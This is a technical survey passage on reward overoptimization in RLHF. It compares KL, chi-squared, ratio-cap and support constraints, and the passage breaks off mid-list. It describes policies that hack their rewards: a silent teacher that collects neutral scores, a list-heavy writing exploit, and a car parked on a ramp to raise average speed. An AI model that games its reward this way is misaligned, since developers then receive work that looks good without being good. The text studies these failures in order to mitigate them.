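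The transformation also increased large scores while the penalty coefficient stayed at 1, so part of the collapse may come from a relatively weaker penalty rather than the shape of the tail. In another experiment, a policy under a KL penalty exploited an unmodified reward model, and its rewards became heavier-tailed. Measurements on ordinary responses can therefore miss what a policy encounters once it starts to exploit the reward model. The result does not show that the theorem's condition held, because the theorem concerns the reference policy's tail.

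### Why light-tailed reward models still fail

If open reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain why the gold reward rose and fell in the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy's errors depend on the true value. Responses that the proxy overrates may have features that people actively dislike, so selecting for the error also selects for low quality. They also mention that a stronger search might still find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's 2022 reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

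Dependence seems the most likely of these explanations, given the exploits in the ensemble experiments. When a summary copies twice as much of a post, the extra copying both raises its score and makes it a worse summary. This doesn't require a rare or extreme score, and the counterexample above shows that dependence is enough to lower the true value.

The weight of the tail is also a less reliable guide when errors and true values depend on each other. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case where the true value follows an exponential distribution and the error is heavy-tailed and depends on it. Optimizing the proxy drives the true value to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from mathematical results on Goodhart's law that harmful failure is plausibly the default under strong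 optimization. The tail measurements do not establish this, because the outcome depends on how errors relate to true values in a particular system, and the measurements do not show that relationship.

### When the reference policy is itself a prediction

The reference policy is usually a language model trained to predict what people write, and developers trust the people, not the model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a small KL divergence from a predictor of trusted behavior does not imply a small divergence from the behavior itself.

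Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1 percent. The KL divergence of the people from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model counts as an excellent imitation. A policy that copies the model has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training penalizes a predictor heavily for ruling out things people do, but only lightly for leaving some probability on things they don't.

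Cohen and colleagues then show that a very good predictor must assign some probability to bad behavior in new situations. Their theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. Any such hypothesis can be modified so that people act as before until an unprecedented event occurs, then switch to maximizing the reward.

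The modified program is $\Delta$ bits longer than the original, and $\Delta$ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Its initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so the data have not changed this ratio. The predictor must therefore give the switch a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, and a policy that makes the switch incurs a penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats. If $\Delta$ is 20, that is about 14 nats.

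The policy incurs this penalty only once, no matter how long the new behavior lasts. After the switch, the new behavior is part of the predictor's input, so the predictor assigns high probability to its continuing. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The trained policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model, which was also the reference policy, wrote the student's. The reward was a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. The policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, and its design made it impossible to go over.

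With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, more of them fit in the conversation, which increased the total reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which the base model also assigned high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently.

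When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them.

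A KL budget of 20 nats averages only 0.08 nats per token in this setup. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average, but empty turns were just as common as in shorter conversations with 10 nats and more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can stay close to the reference policy while pushing a predictor into a simple pattern that people would not follow. The theorem also relies on reward-maximizing behavior being simple to describe, which the experiment does not test because silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also did only seven training runs, and they discarded one because its policy had learned to obtain much less reward than the others.

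Their proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but changes the reference policy to a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20 percent, 1 percent and zero, the predictor gives it zero. As long as the correct hypothesis is among them, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people have of taking it. Any policy within a given KL budget of the predictor is therefore also within that budget of the trusted people's policy.

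The probabilities usually add to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to build such a predictor efficiently for language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might omit an important hypothesis.

### Capping and reshaping the reward

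A more direct countermeasure to heavy tails is to limit how high any single response can score. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. In the one-in-a-million example, holding the exploit to 1 percent requires a coefficient of 108. Capping scores at 1 reduces the required coefficient to about 0.11, which is within the range developers use.

A cap on the reward helps most when good responses can reach it too. If two responses have the same score, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds from the reference policy. Suppose one response in a hundred reaches the cap of 1 legitimately, and the exploit is one in a million. The good responses are then 10,000 times as common as the exploit, and they remain so after training, however weak the KL penalty. If no ordinary response scores close to the cap, a weak penalty will still let the exploit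 dominate. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and ordinary responses scoring 0, the exploit would make up more than 99 percent of the output.

The cap must apply to each response's reward, not to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the policy's average reward. A rare exploit with an enormous score can raise that average to where the function is nearly flat. Improving ordinary responses then barely raises the objective, so the KL penalty pulls them back toward the reference policy.

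Caps also helped in experiments with ordinary reward models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), lowering the maximum reward during PPO reduced reward hacking, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Sigmoid-like reward-shaping functions worked better when they were centered so that the policy's early responses fell on the steepest part, where differences in quality affect the reward most. A function that rose slowly at first and then leveled off abruptly gave lower win rates early in training and led to reward hacking later.

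In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove small differences in score. When one reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, its scores for correct names ranged from −1.3 to −19.3, although all were equally good answers. A policy trained on such scores can learn whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring names. The researchers estimate the uncertainty of each score by randomly switching off parts of the reward model, then group responses whose scores are too close to tell apart and give each group a single reward. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, policies trained this way were never significantly worse than policies trained on the original scores, and were often much better.

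This method addresses small errors, and most of its theory assumes that each error is less than half the gap between neighboring levels of quality. An exploit that scores 1,000 violates that assumption. Grouping would leave it at the top because it scores far above every other response.

Reshaping does little to fix errors in the ranking itself. A sigmoid changes the gap between two responses' scores but not their order, so best-of-n makes the same choices with or without it. If a reward model scores lists above equally good prose, a policy trained on the reshaped score will still write more lists, though perhaps more slowly. Bounding the scores is also not enough to prevent exploitation. In the silent teacher case, each of the student's replies earned between 0 and 1, and the policy exploited the reward by collecting many mediocre scores instead of one extreme one.

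In some tasks, extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few very large gains and losses account for much of the result. If developers clip its rewards, the agent is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

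## Chi-squared and support constraints compared with KL

A cap on the reward limits how much an exploit can increase it. Developers can also limit the density ratio, which is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. KL does this only weakly, because it penalizes the logarithm of that ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the ratio itself, which takes only a small change to DPO.

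### How far a reward model's accuracy carries over

When the comparisons come from the reference policy, the reward model should be roughly accurate on that policy's responses. Suppose its root-mean-square error there is $\varepsilon$. Let $e$ be its error on a single response and $z$ the density ratio of that response under a new policy $\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average error satisfies

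$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2]}\;\varepsilon = \sqrt{C_\pi}\;\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z].$$

$C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient, and a low value means the data cover the new policy well. It is 1 for the reference policy and 10 for a policy that picks evenly from one tenth of the reference policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence is $(C_\pi - 1)/2$, so a chi-squared penalty directly limits the factor by which the reward model's error can grow.

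Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to the one-in-a-million exploit. Suppose the exploit, which scores 1,000, has a true reward of 0. Under the reference policy, the mean squared error is $1000^2 \times 0.000001 = 1$, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. A policy that uses the exploit 1 percent of the time has a density ratio of 10,000 on it and a coverage coefficient of about 101. The formula then limits the average error to 10.05, and the actual figure is 10. The policy's chi-squared divergence is about 50, while its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

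KL divergence is at most $\log C_\pi$, so a small coverage coefficient guarantees a small KL divergence. But the coverage coefficient can be large even when KL divergence is small. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, its KL divergence is about 0.02 nats and its coverage coefficient is about a million.

### The change to direct preference optimization

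At the optimum of a penalized objective, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the result. This condition links each response's reward to its density ratio. For the KL penalty, the link is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log z + \text{constant},$$

and for the chi-squared penalty it is

$$r(x,y) = \beta z + \text{constant},$$

where the constant depends only on the prompt. Under KL, a reward lead of $\Delta$ multiplies the density ratio by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Under chi-squared, it only adds $\Delta/\beta$.

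DPO uses the first link to avoid training a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta\log z$ and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The constant cancels because only differences in reward matter. Huang and colleagues' method, called χPO, keeps this procedure and changes one function. Both methods maximize

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\Big),$$

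where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO uses $\phi(z) = \log z$, and χPO uses $\phi(z) = z + \log z$. The method also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to a fixed range.

The extra logarithm means that χPO still includes a KL penalty. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy may give a poor response a probability of exactly zero. The rewards then can't be recovered from the policy, because a response with an even lower reward would also have a probability of zero. The logarithm prevents this because it falls without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Its weight can be very small without changing the form of the guarantee. Developers who train a separate reward model can use a chi-squared penalty alone.

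The new link limits the largest density ratio. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Then $z + \log z$ can differ by at most $R/\beta$ between two responses to the same prompt. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. No response can therefore have a $z + \log z$ above $1 + R/\beta$, so no density ratio can exceed $1 + R/\beta$ either. Under KL, the corresponding limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. If $R/\beta$ is 10, the limit is 11 with the new link and about 22,026 under KL.

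### What the guarantee covers

A simplified version of the argument, with a separate reward model and a pure chi-squared penalty, shows why penalizing $C_\pi$ works. The trained policy's score may overstate its true reward by up to $\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\varepsilon$, while the penalty subtracts $\beta C_\pi/2$, apart from a constant. Because the penalty grows faster with $C_\pi$ than the possible error does, the error can exceed $\beta C_\pi/2$ by at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, whatever the value of $C_\pi$. A KL penalty can't limit the error this way, because $C_\pi$ may be enormous even when KL is tiny.

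Now compare the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. The trained policy has the best penalized score, so the true reward it gives up is at most

$$\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}\;\varepsilon + \frac{\beta\, C_{\pi^*}}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from too strong a penalty, and the third is the loss from too weak a one. With the best choice of $\beta$, the total is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\pi^*$ has a coverage coefficient of 4, the trained policy loses at most 0.4 compared with $\pi^*$.

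The theorem for χPO has the same form. With $n$ comparisons, a suitable $\beta$, and a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The theorem has four main assumptions:

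- The reference policy wrote the responses in the comparisons.
- Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R$.
- The model can represent the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty.
- The rewards implied by any policy it can represent differ by at most $V$ for the same prompt.

The important part of the formula is $C_{\pi^*}$. The trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly, a property called single-policy coverage. For DPO, the usual guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. If one such policy always gives a one-in-a-million response, its coverage coefficient is a million, and the guarantee requires a correspondingly large dataset even when a good policy has a coefficient of 2.

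The formula is much more useful for showing how the loss scales than for calculating its actual value. Even if $R$ and $V$ were 1, $C_{\pi^*}$ were 2 and the logarithm were only 100, which is far too small for a language model, the constants in the proof would require billions of comparisons to bring the loss below 0.1. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C_{\pi^*}$, which developers don't know. They can choose $\beta$ without knowing it, but the bound is then weaker, proportional to $C_{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root.

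Guarantees based on single-policy coverage also depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which a single reward explains people's choices. No single reward can do so if the choices form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, as they may in practice. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no algorithm can always achieve such a guarantee, even if it only has to determine which of two known candidates describes people's preferences.

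The "true reward" in the theorem is whatever reward explains the annotators' choices, so if annotators prefer longer answers for poor reasons, length counts as part of that reward. The theorem's guarantee protects against errors from limited data in poorly covered regions, which include regressional Goodhart and much of extremal Goodhart, but not against flaws in the preferences themselves.

### An example in which the data are silent

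Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. With $n = 1{,}000$ comparisons, their example has these values:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Even given that one is good and the other bad, the learner then can't determine which is which from the comparisons and may confuse them. No method can reliably find the good one, but a cautious method can still choose the reliable response, which appears often in the data.

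With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL optimum chooses the bad response 96 percent of the time and has an average true reward of about 0.02. The χPO optimum chooses the reliable response more than 99 percent of the time and has an average true reward of nearly 0.5. A stronger KL penalty helps, but even with the best $\beta$, the KL optimum chooses the reliable response only about 94 percent of the time. A $\beta$ below that value puts more probability on the bad response, and a $\beta$ above it leaves more on the worthless "other" response.

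So a well-tuned KL penalty doesn't fail badly in this example. The larger difference is how fast the loss shrinks with more data. In a version of the example with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss can fall no faster than $1/\log n$ in the number of comparisons $n$, for any $\beta$, and that adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't fix this. χPO's loss falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million divides $1/\sqrt{n}$ by about 32 but only halves $1/\log n$.

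The example also reproduces an effect that several groups have seen in DPO, where training makes both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data less likely. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of the reliable response falls from 50 percent to 4 percent, even though it is the best response in the data, and the lost probability goes to a response that the data never included.

### The summarization experiment

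Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged each policy's summaries against those in a reference dataset. The table gives average win rates over three runs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
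| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting (the first row), χPO and DPO are too close to tell apart. χPO did much better when the penalty was weak or training ran longer. Its main benefit here is that developers can choose $\beta$ and the stopping point less carefully. Its best policy wasn't clearly better than DPO's, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it also got worse between the second and fourth epochs.

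The comparison favors χPO in two ways. At the same $\beta$, χPO restrains the policy more than DPO does, because it adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. Huang and colleagues also tuned two extra parameters of χPO for each setting.

One of those parameters softened the penalty. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so the researchers allowed $z^{1/4}$ to replace $z$, which turns a ratio of 10,000 into 10. Judging by the listed parameters, five of the six settings used the softened version. It penalizes large ratios more than KL but less than chi-squared, and Huang and colleagues expect it to have a similar guarantee that improves more slowly with data. The experiment is therefore evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general, but only weak evidence for the exact penalty in the theorem.

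Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, also found that adding a chi-squared term could make training numerically unstable in practice, and their main algorithms leave it out. Their methods learn from ratings of how much better one response is, as well as from which response won. Accurate ratings remove the factor that grows exponentially with $R$, but the basic guarantee still depends on the worst-covered policy. With the chi-squared term, it depends on the coverage of the optimal policy instead.

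A chi-squared penalty may matter more when scores have extreme values, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with heavy-tailed rewards.

### Three constraints on the same exploits

A cap on the density ratio is simpler than either penalty. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, applies such a cap. If it keeps the top-scoring tenth of the trusted distribution, each remaining action becomes ten times as likely, and no other policy with a ratio cap of 10 has a higher average score. Its worst-case bound holds even if the developers don't know which actions have inflated scores.

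Suppose that the reference policy uses an exploit with probability $p$, and that the exploit scores $G$ more than every other response. At the chi-squared optimum, its new probability is

$$p + p(1-p)\frac{G}{\beta},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. The table applies the three constraints to two exploits, with $\beta = 1$ for both penalties:

| | Exploit A, which scores 1,000 | Exploit B, which scores 10 |
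|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0001% | 5% |
| KL penalty | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.1% | 52.5% |
| Ratio cap of 10 | at most 0.001% | at most 50% |

Holding Exploit A, the earlier one-in-a-million response, to 1 percent of the output takes a KL coefficient of about 108 but a chi-squared coefficient of only 0.1. The policy can still learn under the chi-squared penalty. If one response in a hundred is good and scores 1, then with these coefficients, good responses rise to about 11 percent of the output under the chi-squared penalty but stay at about 1 percent under the KL penalty.

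Even the strictest constraint in the table does little against exploit B. A policy that uses the exploit half the time has a chi-squared divergence of only about 2. The average error formula still holds. If the exploit's true reward is 0, the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 2.2. With a coverage coefficient of 5.3, the formula allows an average error of up to 5.1, and the actual average error is 5. Staying close to the reference policy limits how much existing errors grow, so it can't help much when common responses already have large errors.

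The list exploit that Eisenstein and colleagues found probably belongs to this type. If lists were as common in the starting policy's outputs as in the preference data, about 8 percent, then the rise to 50 percent was a density ratio of only about 6, and a cap of 10 would have allowed it. More preference data of the same kind might not help either, since the reward model had already been trained on many lists.

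### Staying within the data

A support constraint limits the policy to responses that are sufficiently likely under the data distribution and lets it choose freely among them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) applies this idea one token at a time, with a method called behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO).

Dai and colleagues' reward model keeps the language model's original output layer next to the scoring head. They train that layer to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. BSPO counts a token the policy writes as unsupported if the layer gives it a probability below 0.0001.

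PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. After an unsupported token, BSPO trains the critic to predict −15, which is lower than any reward the policy could get. The policy then learns to avoid such tokens. BSPO does not apply this penalty to supported tokens, however far they take the policy from its starting point.

Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method keeps raising the policy's reward model score until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The actual method relies on a learned estimate of which tokens are supported, and its published algorithm can also include a KL penalty.

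One test of whether unsupported tokens are a good warning sign compared responses generated during ordinary PPO with responses from the starting policy. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of pairs when the responses were supported, and on 58 to 62 percent when they weren't. Some of the drop may come from selection, since unsupported responses were more common later in PPO, after training had favored whatever the proxy overrated.

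The main experiments used the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward kept rising. Most of the alternatives, which included PPO with a KL penalty and two conservative ensembles of four reward models, eventually overoptimized. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to decline.

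In another test, Dai and colleagues trained on real preference data and used GPT-4o in place of the gold model. These are the win rates against the starting policy:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest ensemble score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test is more convincing than the gold-model results because its judge, GPT-4o, was separate from the reward model. However, the test didn't include a separate KL-penalty baseline, and each result relies on a single judge.

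BSPO tests support one token at a time, so it counts a hundred-token response as supported even if each token has a probability just above 0.0001 and the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-400}$. A cap on the density ratio of whole responses would keep such a response extremely rare. BSPO relies on the strong assumption that the reward model remains accurate on new combinations of familiar tokens. An exploit made of ordinary phrases, such as needless flattery, could pass the test at every token.

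Length was a partial exception. PPO and one of the ensembles produced answers close to the maximum length, while BSPO's answers stayed moderate, although BSPO does not target length. This may be because continuing past a natural ending requires a token that rarely appears there in the data.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO can't correct a reward model that learned the wrong preferences. They also warn that a prompt unlike any in the reward model's data may have no supported response.

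### Pessimistic best-of-n

Best-of-n caps the density ratio at $n$, so ten samples give the same worst-case protection as a ratio cap of 10. The protection weakens as $n$ grows. Exploit A appears in about 0.1 percent of batches of a thousand responses but in 63 percent of batches of a million, and best-of-n returns it whenever it appears. Exploit B appears in 40 percent of batches of ten and 99 percent of batches of a hundred.

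In 2025, Audrey Huang and other coauthors proposed a pessimistic alternative in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* The system draws many responses and scores them, but no longer returns the top one automatically. It gives each response a weight of

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{score} - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the weights average 1. It then picks a response at random, with probability in proportion to its weight, which it does by rejection sampling.

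These weights are the density ratios of the chi-squared optimum, so drawing more responses brings the system closer to a fixed, cautious policy instead of pushing it further toward the highest score. With $\beta = 1$, exploit A makes up about 0.1 percent of the output whether the system draws a million responses or a billion. Developers can use extra computation without guessing how many responses best-of-n can draw before its results start to get worse.

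They still have to choose $\beta$, and the right value may differ from prompt to prompt. Hsu and colleagues' Best-of-Tails addresses this by setting the degree of caution separately for each prompt. Neither method does much about exploit B, which would still make up about half the output of the pessimistic version at $\beta = 1$.

### Good responses that are rare

All these constraints treat a rare good response the same way as a rare exploit. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, and a correct solution scores 1 and everything else scores 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL optimum gives the solution 96 percent of the time. The chi-squared optimum gives it 1.1 percent of the time, and a ratio cap of 10 allows at most 1 percent.

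For the solution to appear half the time, the chi-squared penalty must be weakened to a $\beta$ of about 0.002. At that setting, exploit A would also make up about half the output. The penalty can't separate the two because the penalized objective depends only on the score and the density ratio.

The harm from losing rare, excellent answers depends on the task. If an exact check confirms that a rare solution is correct, its high score is good evidence, and a strict constraint mostly prevents learning. If the score comes from a reward model that has seen nothing similar, it is weak evidence, and losing a few excellent answers may be acceptable. Choosing the threshold for a support constraint involves a similar tradeoff. In Dai and colleagues' tests, thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked about equally well. The policy improved more slowly at 0.001, possibly because the method ruled out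 some tokens that the data supported, and at 0.0000001, where it may have let through unsupported tokens.

Developers can recover some of the rare good responses by training in rounds. With a ratio cap of 10 per round, a response that starts at one in a thousand can reach 1 percent, then 10 percent, then 100 percent. If the reward model stays the same, three rounds give only as much protection as a single cap of 1,000. If people compare the current policy's responses before each new round, updating the reward model on those comparisons can correct a response's score if it is wrong, before the next round makes the response up to ten times as common.

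## Constraining the states an agent reaches

The constraints discussed so far apply to single responses. Many AI systems act over multiple steps, and each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so small changes in behavior can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalizes an agent for reaching states that a trusted policy rarely reaches.

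### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under the behavior they have in mind. In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate highway traffic. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a policy optimized for average speed parks one of these cars on the on-ramp, so highway traffic moves quickly while the drivers behind the parked car never arrive.

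Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as an imitation of human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Learned reward models usually meet this requirement. If a model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The definition puts no limit on how far the two rewards diverge in states the base policy never visits.

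This definition of reward hacking is narrower than overoptimization. If training raises the true reward and then loses half of the gain, the policy has overoptimized the proxy, but it does not count as reward hacking because its true reward is still higher than the base policy's.

The parked car is partly a causal failure, because blocking the ramp raises average speed without shortening commutes. A penalty on unusual states addresses it as an extremal failure. The penalty doesn't correct the faulty proxy, but is meant to keep the agent in states where higher average speed goes with shorter commutes.

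### How small changes in action add up

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the distribution of states $s$ and actions $a$ that it visits:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The average reward over this distribution is the policy's return, $J(\pi, R)$.

Suppose an agent starts in a safe state and may move to a bad state that it can't leave. At each step, the base policy has a 0.1 percent chance of moving there, and the trained policy has a 2 percent chance. In the safe state, the two policies' choices differ by only 0.04 nats per step. After 100 steps, however, the base policy has reached the bad state 10 percent of the time and the trained policy 87 percent.

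Similarly, in a simulation of insulin treatment, one policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, to save money, but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

A KL penalty captures this drift if it sums the divergence over all steps, which gives about 1.8 nats in the two-state example. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the average divergence per step can't guarantee safety in every environment. For any fixed penalty of this kind, they construct an environment with a long enough horizon that some policy beats the base policy on the penalized score but has a lower true reward. Cohen and colleagues' advice to track total KL addresses the same problem.

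A bound in *SAT* (2026), a paper on training several language-model agents together, shows how the problem grows with the horizon. If the KL divergence in every state is at most $\delta$, the distribution of visited states shifts by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

The factor in front of the root is 18 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### A lower bound on true improvement

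The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues bounds the true reward that a policy gains over the base policy. Let $G$ be that gain and $\tilde G$ the policy's gain in an r-correlated proxy, each measured in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy. Then

$$G \ \ge\ \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The square-root term is the most that error could contribute to the proxy gain. It grows with $\chi^2$, which measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. This $\chi^2$ omits the factor of one half used in the previous section, so it is twice as large as the divergence there.

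To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to $\pi$ can raise the remainder's average by at most the square-root term. Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

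With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the square-root term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8 = 0.375$. With $r = 0.3$, the square-root term is 0.95, and the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any true gain. No policy with $\chi^2 = 1$ can gain more than 1 standard deviation of proxy reward, so a weakly correlated proxy guarantees improvement only for policies close to this maximum.

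The theorem applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits. In some environments the bound is never positive, even though better policies exist. But the bound is zero for the base policy itself, so a policy that maximizes it can't have a lower true reward than the base policy.

Maximizing the bound is equivalent to maximizing

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

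where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation under the base policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, but developers rarely know $r$.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation $r$. With both rewards rescaled as above, and $p$ the policy's average proxy reward, the true gain is at least

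$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

In the example with $r = 0.8$, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. The two bounds are positive for the same policies, so the new one guarantees larger gains but doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policy.

### Estimating the divergence

A language model computes the probability of its own response, but how often a policy reaches a given state has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the occupancy measures of the current policy and the base policy with a discriminator, a network trained to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from. If the discriminator is trained perfectly, its output $d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of that ratio.

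Each round of ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization) runs both policies, updates the discriminator, and subtracts a penalty proportional to $e^{d(s,a)}$ from the proxy reward. PPO then updates the policy on the adjusted reward. The algorithm also clips the penalty because the exponential can become so large that, without clipping, numerical errors stopped training.

In the insulin simulation, the discriminator's estimates were close to the exact values. But Liu and colleagues found that in some other environments, the original ORPO code updated the discriminator too few times per round, and the resulting policies still visited states that the base policy never reached, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

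### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on five tasks:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short average commute.
- In pandemic policy, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In glucose control, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin.
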